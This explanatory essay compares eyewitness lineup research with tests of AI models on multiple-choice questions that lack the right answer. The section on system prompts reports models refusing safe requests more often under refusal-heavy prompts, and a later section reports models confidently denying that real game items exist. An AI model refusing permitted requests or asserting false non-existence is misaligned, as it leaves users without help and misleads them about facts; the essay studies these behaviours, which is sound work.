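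Instructions given before the crime also seem to affect witnesses' willingness to pick someone more than their accuracy. In *The effect of pre-event instructions on eyewitness identification* (2023), Baldassari, Moore and colleagues told some participants that they would watch a crime and complete a lineup later, and told others only to watch a video. The forewarned participants picked someone more often, but the researchers found no evidence that the warning helped participants tell guilty suspects from innocent ones.

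### Warning AI models

Góral and colleagues gave AI models three versions of their two-option questions. In one they warned the model that the right answer might not be among the options, in another they gave no warning, and in the third they ordered the model to choose even if both options were wrong. The table shows how often models rejected both options on simple arithmetic questions, either by objecting or by giving the unlisted answer.

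| Model | Warned | Nothing said | Ordered to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 65% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 58% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |

These models date from 2024, so their scores don't show how current models behave. The differences between columns are still informative, because every model in the table got at least 93% of the control questions right when the answer was listed. The warning completely changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour but barely affected GPT-4o's. GPT-4o mini did worse with the warning than without it, and Llama did better when ordered to choose than when told nothing.

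Some of this oddness probably comes from the prompt, which also told models to respond solely with A or B. A warned model could pass only by disobeying that instruction. When Góral and colleagues tried six wordings of the instruction without a warning, Llama's average rose to 80%. They also replaced the numbers with random nouns, so a model had to answer an arithmetic problem with "chair" or "apple". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked one every time. Models that can add are unlikely to mistake either noun for a sum, so these picks show obedience to the required format and are little evidence of whether the models could detect a missing answer.

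Training models to follow instructions may have contributed. When the prompt did not mention a missing answer, the basic version of Qwen2-Math-7B passed 99% of the time, and the version trained on human preferences passed 16%. DeepSeekMath-7B's rate also fell, from 92% to 12%, after training on instructions, but rose to 100% after further training on preferences.

The order to choose had a more consistent effect when the options were dangerous. Góral and colleagues wrote 50 questions whose options were all unsafe or plainly wrong, such as two bad ways of using household bleach. GPT-4o declined to choose on 98% of them when warned, 88% when told nothing and 68% when ordered to choose. The other two models they tested also declined less often when told nothing than when warned, and least often when ordered to choose.

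Góral and colleagues gave a similar test to 50 people recruited through social media. Each answered 27 ordinary questions and three trick questions with no right option. Participants averaged 26.5 on the ordinary questions and noticed 2.02 of the trick ones. The researchers concluded that over 80% had struggled with the trick questions, but their own figures contradict this. An average of 2.02 means about 49 misses in total. Fourteen people missed all three trick questions, which makes 42 misses. The other seven could involve at most seven more people, so at least 29 of the 50 noticed every trick question.

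The people therefore seem to divide into a majority who nearly always objected and a minority who never did. This split would be surprising if everyone had the same modest ability to notice a missing answer. It makes more sense if some people thought they had to choose an option, as some of Malpass and Devine's witnesses may have done.

### Wording and penalties

Kim and Jung tested newer models with three instructions about abstaining. All three stated the points for right answers, wrong answers and ABSTAIN. The first added only that the model should maximise its expected score. The second told the model to abstain if it was unsure, and the third to abstain if none of the choices was correct. The table shows how often models picked a wrong option after the right one was removed, counting only questions they had always answered correctly.

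| Model | Points only | Abstain if unsure | Abstain if no choice is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

The explicit warning reduced wrong picks for every model, by roughly a third to a half for five of them and by about 70% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. Telling models to abstain when unsure helped much less, and three of the six picked wrong options slightly or clearly more often. This makes sense if the models were not unsure of the answer itself. When a model has just worked out that 6 × 7 is 42, an instruction about being unsure may not seem to apply, even if 42 is missing from the list.

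Mickes and colleagues found that a warning added almost nothing once witnesses had a way to decline. Kim and Jung's models could abstain under all three instructions, yet the warning still helped a great deal. The options' labels may explain the difference. The witnesses' option was labelled "not present", which already implied that the culprit might be missing, whereas ABSTAIN doesn't imply that a right answer might be missing. If that is the reason, a tester could get much of the benefit of a warning just by labelling the option "none of these is correct".

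The size of the penalty hardly mattered. GPT-5-mini's rate stayed between 12.8% and 13.2% whether the penalty for a wrong answer was half a point, one point or two, and no other model's rate moved by more than 1.5 points. But Kim and Jung changed the penalty only in prompts that already contained the explicit warning. A larger penalty might matter more in prompts without the warning, or if it went well beyond two points.

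Kim and Jung didn't offer ABSTAIN when the right answer was listed, so these results can't show whether the warning made models better at detecting a missing answer or just more likely to abstain. The instruction "abstain if unsure" had a weak effect, which is a reason to doubt that a general push towards caution explains all of the warning's effect.

### System prompts and unsafe requests

Researchers have separated the two effects for a different kind of declining. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (November 2026) covers 13 models that had to refuse unsafe requests and answer safe ones. The researchers kept the requests the same and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. They used eight kinds of prompt, including ones that told the model to answer directly, refuse harmful requests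 or ask for clarification. Each kind came in a vague version, an explicit version and one that also told the model what to do in doubtful cases.

All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt emphasised refusing than when it emphasised answering. The average c, which is lower when models refuse more, was 0.30 with the prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.55 with those that emphasised answering. The kind of prompt explained 28.6% of the variation in c that remained after accounting for the other factors, but only 8.0% of the corresponding variation in d′.

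Making the prompts more specific lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. At those average values, a model would refuse 75% of unsafe requests with a vague prompt and 80% with the most specific one. The share of safe requests it refused would also rise, from 4.6% to 5.8%. A tester who looked only at unsafe requests could easily mistake the extra refusals for better judgment.

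The finding resembles what Mickes and colleagues found for witnesses, but it may not apply to questions where the right answer is missing. Recognising a dangerous request is a different skill from noticing that a list lacks the right answer, and an instruction could prompt a model to make a check it would otherwise skip. The measurements also have weaknesses. An AI model classified the responses, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 69% of a sample of 105. Three frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, received only 28 to 30 of the requests, so the results mainly describe smaller open models.

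### Options for declining

A witness who has noticed that the culprit is missing can still find it harder to decline than to choose. A child, for example, may not want to tell an adult that none of the photographs is right. Some researchers therefore add a silhouette with a question mark to the lineup, so that a child can point to it to say "not here". In 2009 Zajac and Karageorge reported that this made children more likely to reject lineups that lacked the culprit, without reducing correct identifications when the culprit was present.

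If that holds up, the silhouette may mainly help children who already think the culprit is missing but would otherwise pick someone to avoid disappointing the adult. Most instructions, such as one to be careful, affect every witness, including those who recognise the culprit. The history of the warning is a reason for caution, though, because the first experiments on it also found no loss of correct identifications.

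A "not sure" option also gives witnesses who cannot decide an alternative to guessing or rejecting the lineup. Weber and Perfect found in 2012 that witnesses seldom volunteered that they didn't know, but often said so when the researchers offered it as a response. Those who still gave an answer were then more accurate on average. We would expect this if the least certain witnesses take the new option, so it doesn't mean that anyone's memory has improved.

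Wang and colleagues compared ways for AI models to decline. They removed the right answer from multiple-choice questions about videos, then either listed "None of the above" as an option, left it off the list but told the model to write it if no option was correct, or left it off and gave no hint. The table shows how often some of the models detected that the answer was missing.

| Model | Accuracy, answer listed | Printed option | Permission only | Neither |
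|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.9% | 33.9% | 43.6% | 2.4% |
| MiMo-VL 7B | 64.3% | 40.9% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 68.1% | 23.0% | 9.3% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 67.0% | 17.4% | 16.2% | 0.7% |
| InternVL3 8B | 66.4% | 11.9% | 1.1% | 0% |

Models almost never objected without a hint. Most detected more missing answers with a printed option than with permission alone, including eight of the 11 tested on the first set of videos. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with permission, both on that set and on a second one. The largest exception, Qwen2.5-Omni, scored 61.7% with permission alone, but Wang and colleagues don't trust the figure because its responses often broke down into repetition and invented dialogue. Eltahir and colleagues likewise found that all 11 of their language models made fewer false commitments when "none" was on the list.

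No model could be expected to reach 100%, because the models got about a third of the questions wrong even when the answer was listed. If a model can't identify what happened in a video, it often can't detect that the right description is missing. Qwen3-VL chose the printed option more often when it came third (30%) than when it came first (18%).

Wang and colleagues then told two of the models to analyse the video, evaluate each option against it and decide whether any option was correct. With the printed option, Qwen3-VL's detection rate rose from 17.4% to 48.2%, and InternVL3.5's from 13.6% to 25.7%. With permission alone, the rates rose from 16.2% to 49.9% and from 6.5% to 18.6%. Qwen3-VL's average response to the questions with a printed option grew from about 8 tokens (pieces of words) to more than 1,000. The instructions also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 3.1 points for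 Qwen3-VL and 2.2 for InternVL3.5.

Telling a model to check each option might improve discriminability by giving it more evidence to decide with, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The longer prompt also ended with a reminder that models could reject every option, which might have made them more willing to do so regardless of what they had found. And because the ordinary questions had no "None of the above" option, the small loss of accuracy on them doesn't show how often step-by-step checking would lead a model to reject a right answer. Adding the option to those questions would measure this.

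### Absence and ignorance

"None of these is right" is a claim about the list that can be false, while "I don't know" describes only the knowledge of the person or model answering. The relative value of the two responses depends on whether the list contains the right answer.

| Response | Right answer listed | Right answer missing |
|---|---|---|
| Picks an option | Right or wrong | False commitment |
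| "None of these is right" | False claim | Correct |
| "I don't know" | Unhelpful, but may be honest | Avoids an error, but doesn't report the absence |

If there is only one way to decline, the responses in the last two rows become indistinguishable. The discouraging instruction used by Mickes and colleagues told witnesses to choose "not present" unless they were completely certain, so many who were merely unsure must have claimed that the culprit was absent. If half of all lineups contained the culprit, a suspect whose lineup was rejected would have had a 22% chance of being guilty after the ordinary warning and a 34% chance after the discouraging instruction. Police would have had more rejections with the discouraging instruction, but each would have been weaker evidence of innocence.

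The same problem affects any AI test with a single ABSTAIN option, including the Arctic test by Wilcox and colleagues.

Models seem to use "None of the above" partly to say that the correct answer isn't listed. Wang and colleagues compared each model's choices with its answers to the original questions. For all nine models in this analysis, the odds of choosing "None of the above" were 2.7 to 5.5 times higher on questions that the model had originally answered correctly. If the option were just a way of admitting ignorance, models should have chosen it more often on questions they had got wrong. Knowing the answer evidently helps a model notice that it is missing, though the models still usually failed to notice.

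A model can also claim that something does not exist without knowing whether it does. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models questions about the computer game Minecraft, including 300 about features that the game's wiki first documented after the models' reference material ended. One question was how much protection copper horse armor gives. Gemma 4 31B replied that the material it had received did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B stated that copper horse armor was not a recognised item and would provide 0 points, but the armor exists and provides 4.

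Thakur and colleagues counted only admissions of ignorance as correct abstentions. They could turn extended reasoning on and off for 13 of the models. When the models had no reference material, turning it on made eight of the 13 admit ignorance significantly less often, and none more often. Most of the lost admissions became denials that the thing in the question existed. Counting denials as abstentions changed this result, so a tester who scored that way could have missed the effect of extended reasoning. Thakur and colleagues didn't tell the models that the game might contain newer items, and don't know whether such a warning would have reduced the denials.

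These questions had no list of options, but a multiple-choice test can hide the same difference. Suppose two models are each given 100 questions whose options include the right answer and 100 whose options don't, and both decline 30 of the first kind and 60 of the second.

| Response | Model A, answer present | Model A, answer absent | Model B, answer present | Model B, answer absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
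| "None of these is right" | 2 | 50 | 20 | 25 |
| "I don't know" | 28 | 10 | 10 | 35 |
| Picks an option | 70 | 40 | 70 | 40 |

With a single ABSTAIN option, both models would have a d′ of 0.78. But when model A answers "none of these is right", it is correct 50 times out of 52, so a user could act on that answer by looking for more options. Model B is correct 25 times out of 45 when it gives the same answer, which is hardly better than a coin toss. If only "none of these is right" is counted as the response, d′ is 2.05 for A and 0.17 for B.

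A tester should therefore offer both "none of these is right" and "I don't know" on every item, report how often the model chooses each when the right answer is present and when it is absent, and calculate d′ separately for "none of these is right." How much credit "I don't know" deserves depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do in the intended use and on how reliably the model answers the question in its ordinary form. "I don't know" may be the best response if the model usually gets that form wrong, but it is a failure if the model always gets it right.

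A model that can't answer the ordinary question may have good reason to choose "none of these is right". Someone who has forgotten the capital of Australia can still reject a list of Paris, Tokyo and Lima. To check whether a model had a good reason, a tester can ask it afterwards to judge each option separately. If it calls every one wrong, and also accepts the right answer when shown it the same way, the rejection probably reflects knowledge rather than a lucky guess.

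## Showing the options together or one at a time

Some police forces already ask witnesses to judge each face separately. In an ordinary, or simultaneous, lineup, the witness sees everyone together. In 1985 the psychologists Roderick Lindsay and Gary Wells introduced the sequential lineup, which shows one face at a time. They hoped witnesses who couldn't compare the faces would have to use absolute judgment. *Reduction of False Convictions through Improved Identification Procedures* (Steblay, 2012) describes the standard steps.

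1. The officer warns the witness that the culprit may not be among the photographs, and doesn't reveal how many there are.
2. The officer shows one photograph, and the witness decides whether it shows the culprit.
3. Only then does the officer show the next one. The witness can't return to earlier photographs or put two side by side.
4. The officer shows every photograph, even after a yes. A witness who says no to all of them has rejected the lineup.

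In Lindsay and Wells's experiment, 43% of witnesses wrongly identified someone from a simultaneous lineup without the culprit, compared with 17% from a sequential one. When the culprit was present, 50% of witnesses identified him from the sequential lineup, not significantly fewer than from the simultaneous one.

Many laboratories repeated the comparison. Steblay, Jennifer Dysart and Wells combined 72 tests of 13,143 witnesses in a 2011 meta-analysis. Steblay reports these averages.

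| Outcome | Faces together | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit identified | 52% | 38% |
| Filler picked, culprit present | 24% | 24% |
| Anyone picked, culprit absent | 57% | 36% |
| Innocent suspect who resembled the culprit picked | 25% | 13% |

Sequential lineups reduced false identifications, but they also reduced correct ones by 14 percentage points. In the 27 published tests with the most complete designs, they reduced correct identifications by 8 points. Steblay and colleagues judged the formats in those tests by the ratio of correct to false identifications, which was 7.7 for sequential lineups and 5.8 for simultaneous ones.

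That ratio also rises when witnesses become more reluctant to pick anyone. The same averages give nearly the same d′ for both methods, 1.43 for sequential lineups and 1.39 for simultaneous ones. The gap is larger when the innocent suspect was chosen to resemble the culprit, with 0.89 for sequential lineups and 0.63 for simultaneous ones. A d′ calculated from averages across many different experiments is only rough, but these values suggest that much of the apparent improvement came from witnesses being more cautious.

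### More caution or better judgment

Ebbesen and Flowe, in *Simultaneous v. Sequential Lineups*, proposed that witnesses use an absolute standard in both formats but set it lower when they see all the faces together. This would explain why sequential lineups reduce both correct and mistaken identifications, without assuming that witnesses switch from relative to absolute judgment.

*Eyewitness decisions in simultaneous and sequential lineups* (Meissner and colleagues, 2005) tested this idea by having each person make many decisions. In the first experiment, 96 students studied eight faces and then saw 16 lineups, half of them without any of those faces. Showing the lineup faces one at a time reduced correct picks from 57% to 45% and mistaken picks from 42% to 29%. Accuracy, measured on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), was 0.60 when the faces appeared together and 0.61 when they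 appeared one at a time.

Letting students study the faces twice, by contrast, raised accuracy from 0.49 to 0.72 and left their caution unchanged. The experiment could therefore detect an improvement in accuracy, but the sequential format didn't produce one. However, studying eight photographs is quite unlike witnessing a crime.

In 2012, Mickes and colleagues went further and concluded from ROC curves that witnesses distinguish guilty from innocent suspects better when they see the faces together. Only one of their three experiments clearly showed this advantage, according to Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?*

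Wixted and Mickes (2014) explained the advantage with the diagnostic-feature theory, in which witnesses learn what to ignore by comparing faces. A witness who sees six bearded men together can disregard their beards, but one who sees the first man alone doesn't know that the others have beards too.

Shared features do harm because they add noise. Suppose guilty suspects match a witness's memory better than innocent ones by an average of 2 units on the features that differ, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A witness who uses only those features has a d′ of 2. Now suppose the match on the shared features varies independently, with a standard deviation of 0.75. If the witness adds this match to the first, the average difference stays at 2 but the standard deviation rises to √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25, so d′ falls to 1.6.

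This theory and Wells's make opposite predictions about which format should make witnesses more accurate.

### The stopping rule

In *Only your first yes will count*, Horry, Fitzgerald and Mansour (2020) argued that experiments whose results favoured simultaneous lineups had tested a version of the sequential lineup that police would not use. All eight experiments they examined, which compared the formats with ROC curves, treated the witness's first yes as final, so a witness who mistakenly said yes to a filler in position 3 could no longer identify the suspect in position 4.

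Ending a lineup at the first yes can prevent many correct identifications. If a witness has a 10% chance of saying yes to each filler, and the culprit is equally likely to be in any of six positions, the witness will pick a filler before seeing the culprit about 22% of the time. In a simultaneous lineup, the same witness could see that the culprit was a better match.

Horry and colleagues showed 896 people a video of a man stealing cash from a handbag. Some then saw a simultaneous lineup, some an ordinary sequential one, and some a sequential one after being told they could say yes only once. The last group identified the suspect less often and rejected the lineup more often, perhaps because people didn't want to use their only yes too early. Their ROC curve was also worse than the simultaneous group's. The simultaneous and ordinary sequential lineups gave nearly the same results, but only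 about 150 people saw each kind of lineup in each format, so the experiment could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

A worse ROC curve doesn't always mean that witnesses have less evidence. Rotello and Chen simulated both formats with equally good memories and got different curves. When the lineup ended at the first yes, making simulated witnesses very willing to choose someone led to fewer correct identifications, because they usually stopped at a filler. A witness who says yes to everyone identifies the culprit only if the culprit is shown first, which happens one time in six.

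Kaesler and colleagues tried to remove this distortion by fitting a separate model of the witness's decisions to each format. They applied the models to a large set of older studies, eight recent ones and a new experiment. Witnesses were more cautious in sequential lineups, but their underlying ability to tell guilty from innocent people was about the same in both formats. This counts against the diagnostic-feature theory, although the researchers acknowledge that they could have missed a small effect. The result doesn't justify the stopping rule, because a procedure that prevents correct identifications is worse for police whatever the reason.

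Wixted and Mickes replied in 2025 with evidence from lineups that continued after a witness said yes. They reanalysed the laboratory experiment with 6,230 participants that they had used to check their Houston estimates. The percentages below come from the experiment's published counts.

| Outcome | Faces together | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit identified | 64% | 56% |
| Anyone picked, culprit absent | 40% | 42% |
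| Estimated d′ | 1.96 | 1.69 |

Here the sequential format reduced correct identifications without preventing any mistaken ones. That conflicts with the older studies. The stopping rule can't explain the conflict, because Steblay found fewer mistaken picks from sequential lineups whether or not the experimenters stopped at the first yes.

Evidence from real witnesses is also divided. For the Houston robberies, Wixted and Mickes estimated a d′ of 2.93 for simultaneous lineups and 2.03 for sequential ones. Witnesses there picked known innocent fillers from 26% of simultaneous lineups and 35% of sequential ones, a gap that could be due to chance. But in a field experiment that Wells, Steblay and colleagues published in 2015, witnesses picked fillers slightly less often from sequential lineups, according to Palo Alto University's *Sequential Lineup Procedure Shows Advantage over Simultaneous*.

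*Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data using a multinomial processing tree* (2023), by a different group of researchers, notes that ROC studies have found either that simultaneous lineups do better or that the formats do equally well. The original claim that sequential lineups make witnesses more accurate therefore has little support left. It is still unclear whether seeing the faces together makes witnesses more accurate, because the evidence for this comes largely from the theory's supporters and the advantage often fails to appear.

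### Asking twice, and testing the witness first

In an elimination lineup, the witness makes a relative judgment and then an absolute one. Joanna Pozzulo and Lindsay designed it in 1999 for children, who pick someone too readily. The witness sees all the faces together and chooses the one most like the culprit. The officer then removes the others and asks whether the remaining person is the culprit.

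An experiment on 269 students who had watched a film of a theft compared this procedure with three others. When the thief was absent, 77% of the elimination group rejected the lineup, compared with 59% of the sequential group and 46% of the simultaneous group. The researchers reported no significant difference in correct identifications, but each group had only about 35 people per kind of lineup. The published figures imply that when the thief was present, 46% of the elimination group identified the thief, compared with about 66% of the simultaneous group. d′ is about 1.7 for both groups, so the elimination procedure may only have made the students more cautious.

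In the elimination group, 80% of those who saw a lineup with the thief chose him as the closest match, so more than two-fifths of these students then said he wasn't the thief. They may have taken the second question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. The first answer still gives police some information. Witnesses would choose an innocent suspect as the closest match one time in six if he looked no more like the culprit than the fillers do, so being chosen at that stage multiplies the odds of guilt by about 4.8. The figure would be lower if an innocent suspect resembled the culprit more than the fillers do.

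Police can instead test the witness first with a blank lineup, which contains only fillers, before showing a lineup that includes the suspect. The witness must not know that a second lineup will follow. Anyone who picks someone from the blank lineup is certainly wrong, so police can give less weight to that person's later identification. Screening out these witnesses reduced false identifications in Wells's 1984 study, but it also has a drawback.

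Suppose that when the culprit is absent, half of all witnesses pick someone 60% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Of 200 witnesses, 120 would reject a blank lineup, 40 from the first group and 80 from the second. If the next lineup also lacked the culprit, 33% of those 120 would pick someone, compared with 40% of witnesses who had not been screened. To get this modest improvement, police would have to distrust the 80 witnesses who picked someone from the blank lineup, including some who could have recognised the culprit.

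### Probabilities that must add up to 1

A multiple-choice question resembles a simultaneous lineup, and some AI models are designed to score the options only relative to one another. The decision models in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* divide a total probability of 1 among the listed options. If s₁ to sₙ measure how strongly the model supports each of n options, the simplest way to divide the probability is as follows.

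Probability of option i = sᵢ ÷ (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Dividing by the total turns support of 8, 1 and 1 for three options into probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. Support of 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01 gives the same probabilities, although every option has a hundred times less support. The division removes the absolute level of support, which a chooser needs in order to reject the whole list. Equal probabilities don't show that every option is wrong either, because the options could all be equally good.

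We can still interpret the 80% as the chance that an option is right if exactly one of the listed options is right. If the list has only a 50% chance of including the right answer, the option's overall chance of being right is 80% × 50% = 40%, but the model outputs only the 80%.

The researcher Rushab Munot tested three decision models: Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI. In one experiment, Munot took lists with two or more right options and removed the right option that had received the highest probability. On questions that asked which passages supported an answer, Jev's average probability for the next right passage rose from 17% to 66%. The question and that passage stayed the same, so the whole increase came from removing the other passage.

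Munot also gave the models lists of five identical copies of a right option, each labelled with a random code. Each copy should have received a probability of 20%. The gap between the highest and lowest probabilities averaged 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev and 37 to 79 for the other two models, which usually favoured the first copy. A low probability may therefore reflect an option's place in the list as well as the strength of its competitors.

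### Adding "none of the above"

Adding "none of the above" to a list lets a model assign probability to the possibility that no other option is right. Munot added it to lists with no right option. Some lists were filled with random choices from elsewhere in the dataset, and others with the question's own wrong options. The tasks were to choose software tools for a request, passages that supported an answer, or articles of the European Convention on Human Rights violated in a court case. The table shows how often each model chose "none of the above".

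| Wrong options listed | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tools | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Random passages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Question's own wrong passages | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| Articles not violated in the case | 37% | 7% | 17% |

Adding "None of the above" worked almost perfectly when the other choices were irrelevant, but mostly failed on the legal lists. The added option competes with the others for a share of the same total, so it loses whenever a wrong option gets a larger share. The figures for GPT-6 Luna Decisions leave out lists that it refused to answer. It refused 46% of all the lists of random choices, including those without the added option.

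The legal task may be unusually hard for reasons other than the format. A model has to predict what a court decided, and the facts of a case can make a violation look likely even when the judges found none. The court found a violation in 847 of the 1,000 cases in the dataset. A model that has learned this pattern may tend to predict a violation, which is the wrong answer in the other 153 cases.

We also need to know how often the models choose "None" when a right option is available. Munot doesn't report this directly, but a test of option order gives an upper limit. When a list contained one right tool and ended with "None", the models chose the right tool 67% to 80% of the time, so they wrongly chose "None" on at most about a third of those lists.

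### Judging each option separately

Asking a separate yes/no question about each option removes the fixed total, so a model can reject every option or accept several. Munot compared the two formats on lists with two or more right options. For each model and task, he used the probability threshold that worked best, and he counted a list as correct only if the model accepted every right option and no wrong one.

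| Model | Tools: list | Tools: separate | Passages: list | Passages: separate | Articles: list | Articles: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 57% | 31% | 62% | 29% | 52% | 44% |
| Liquid d1 | 46% | 38% | 64% | 27% | 48% | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 34% | 24% | 49% | 27% | 54% | 38% |

The models did worse with separate questions in eight of the nine comparisons. Each format used its own best threshold, so a poorly chosen level of caution can't explain the gap. The models also ranked all the right options above all the wrong ones less often when they judged each option alone.

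One reason may be that a passage's value is easier to see beside the other passage needed to answer the question. A reader needs two passages to decide whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older, one with each player's date of birth. When asked whether Sharapova's passage supported the answer, the models put the probability of yes between 0% and 14%. When asked whether it had information that answered part of the question, they put it between 52% and 96%. The different wording may account for part of the disadvantage of showing options one at a time, which was largest on the passage task.

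As in the diagnostic-feature theory, seeing the alternatives can provide useful information. But the comparison covered only lists with several right options. The advantage could shrink or reverse when no option is right, because a model then gains nothing from working out which one is best.

Judging options separately also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If it accepts 5% of wrong options and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one from a list of ten wrong options about 40% of the time. A tester therefore needs a stricter threshold for longer lists and a rule for cases where the model accepts two options but only one can be right.

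### Elimination and blank tests for a model

An elimination test would first require the model to name the option closest to being right. The tester would then start a new conversation, show the model the question with only that option, and ask whether it is correct. The new conversation matters because a model asked to reconsider may change a right answer, as some of the students seem to have done. With this test, the model can compare the options in the first step and still reject them all in the second.

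Parts of this procedure already exist. In 2024, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge options individually, and it had a 30% error rate on wrong options. At that rate, it might accept at least one option from about two-thirds of lists of three wrong options. An elimination test puts only the closest option through the second step. GPT-4o would then make a false commitment on about 30% of lists if the closest option were no more acceptable than the others, and on up to two-thirds if the closest option were always one it would accept, whenever the list contained one. The true figure is probably in between, since the option that looks closest is also likely to be easier to accept. Running the same test on answer-present items would show how many right answers the second step rejects.

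Every answer-absent item is already a kind of blank lineup. A blank procedure would also use the model's response to decide how far to trust its other answers. A tester can give a model hundreds of blank questions in separate conversations and estimate how readily it picks an option, whereas police get one yes or no from each witness. The blank questions need plausible options. All three decision models would pass a test made of random passages, yet they accepted a listed article on most of the legal lists with no right option.

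A tester can also build a blank test from the user's own question. After the model picks an option, the tester removes it and asks again in a new conversation. If only one option can be right and the first pick was correct, the remaining list has no right answer and the model should decline. A second pick means either that the model accepts wrong options or that the right answer was still on the list, and both are reasons to trust the first pick less. Declining the second time is weaker evidence for the first pick, because a model may also decline when the right answer is on the list.

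## How similar the wrong options are to the right one

Who else is in the lineup makes a good deal of difference to how hard it is to notice that the culprit is missing. *Assessment of Bias in Police Lineups* gives the basic rule that a lineup should have one suspect and at least five fillers, with nothing that makes the suspect stand out. Fillers should normally fit the witness's description, but *Evaluating Lineups You Or Others Have Created*, a guide from the University of Texas at El Paso, quotes official US advice that they should instead share the suspect's main features if the description is too vague or doesn't fit the suspect well.

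Witnesses' descriptions are often incomplete, though, and *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity* notes that matching fillers to an incomplete description can increase false identifications. Suppose the culprit was a young man with short hair and a very thin face, but the witness mentions only his sex, age and hair. An innocent suspect with a thin face might then be the only person in the lineup who has one.

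### The mock-witness test

Wixted and colleagues checked 30 of the Houston lineups by asking mock witnesses, people who had not seen the crimes, to find the suspects from descriptions. In a fair six-person lineup, mock witnesses should pick the suspect about one time in six. If half of them do, something other than memory makes the suspect stand out, and it may influence real witnesses too.

Wells, Leippe and Ostrom (1979), in *Guidelines for empirically assessing the fairness of a lineup*, turned this into a measure called functional size.

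Functional size = number of mock witnesses ÷ number who pick the suspect

If 30 of 60 mock witnesses pick the suspect, the lineup's functional size is 2 (60 divided by 30), and it protects an innocent suspect no better than a fair lineup of two people. Adding fillers whom nobody would pick doesn't increase the functional size.

Functional size doesn't show how the other picks are spread among the fillers. Roy Malpass proposed effective size as a companion measure in *Effective size and defendant bias in eyewitness identification lineups* (1981). If nobody picks three of the six people and the picks are spread evenly over the others, the effective size is three, and the suspect's fair share of the picks is a third. With the 100 or so mock witnesses that Malpass's method uses, the suspect in a fair six-person lineup will usually get between 10 and 24 picks, so a count of 22 doesn't prove bias.

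In *Validity of mock-witness measures for assessing lineup fairness*, Lee, Mansour and Penrod (2022) combined earlier studies and found that these measures predict what real witnesses choose, especially when the culprit is absent. When the culprit is present, the measures predicted choices only if witnesses had a moderately good memory of him.

### How fillers protect an innocent suspect

Suppose 40% of witnesses pick someone from a target-absent lineup. If all six people are equally plausible, the innocent suspect gets a sixth of those picks, so 6.7% of witnesses falsely identify him. If only the suspect and one filler are plausible, and equally so, the suspect gets half of the picks, so 20% of witnesses falsely identify him. In both cases 40% of witnesses are wrong, and their memories are equally good. Good fillers protect the suspect by drawing mistaken picks away from him, an effect that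 critics of ROC curves called filler siphoning.

The number of fillers matters much less than their quality. Wetmore, McAdoo and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of fillers on lineup performance*, simulated witnesses with the WITNESS model and made the innocent suspect closely resemble the culprit. When the fillers matched the culprit poorly or only fairly well, simulated 12-person lineups produced ROC curves no better than those for the suspect alone.

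Poor fillers may also make witnesses more willing to pick someone. In *The Effect of Lineup Member Similarity on Recognition Accuracy*, Flowe and Ebbesen (2006) had students study 12 computer-drawn faces and then try to pick them out of lineups. In half the lineups, a lookalike with one altered feature replaced the studied face. Students picked someone more often and made more mistaken picks when the fillers looked unlike the studied face. Flowe and Ebbesen concluded that people need less evidence to pick a face when the alternatives look wrong. But Smith and colleagues found that witnesses rejected biased lineups more often than fair ones, so it is unclear whether this happens with real faces.

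Fillers can also be too similar. If they were all identical twins of the suspect, even a witness with a perfect memory could only guess. The first experiment in *Lineup fairness* found that people were generally more accurate when more features varied among the lineup members. However, an experiment on suspect-filler similarity whose researchers published their predictions in advance found no advantage for less similar fillers. Witnesses picked the innocent suspect from the lineups with the least similar fillers more often than expected by chance, so those fillers may have been too dissimilar.

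Yang and colleagues point out that a lineup's fairness is different from how similar its members look. Six men who look almost identical can make a fair lineup, and so can six who share only the features in the witness's description, because in both cases the suspect doesn't stand out to someone who has never seen any of the men.

### When the suspect comes from a face database

When an experiment has no designated innocent suspect, researchers can estimate the rate of false identifications by dividing the share of witnesses who pick anyone by the number of people in the lineup, as in the results for the four instructions that Mickes and colleagues compared. This assumes that witnesses pick an innocent suspect no more often than a filler. That is reasonable if police suspected the person because of a tip-off, for example, and chose fillers who fit the description equally well, but less so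 if they found the suspect by searching for a face like the culprit's.

Argueta and colleagues tested that situation with 104 students. The students learned a man's face by separating photographs of him from those of other men. After a one-minute break, they saw six photographs, one at a time. In the target-absent lineups, the innocent suspect was the person facial recognition software ranked closest to the culprit in a database of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police booking photographs. The five fillers for each culprit stayed the same.

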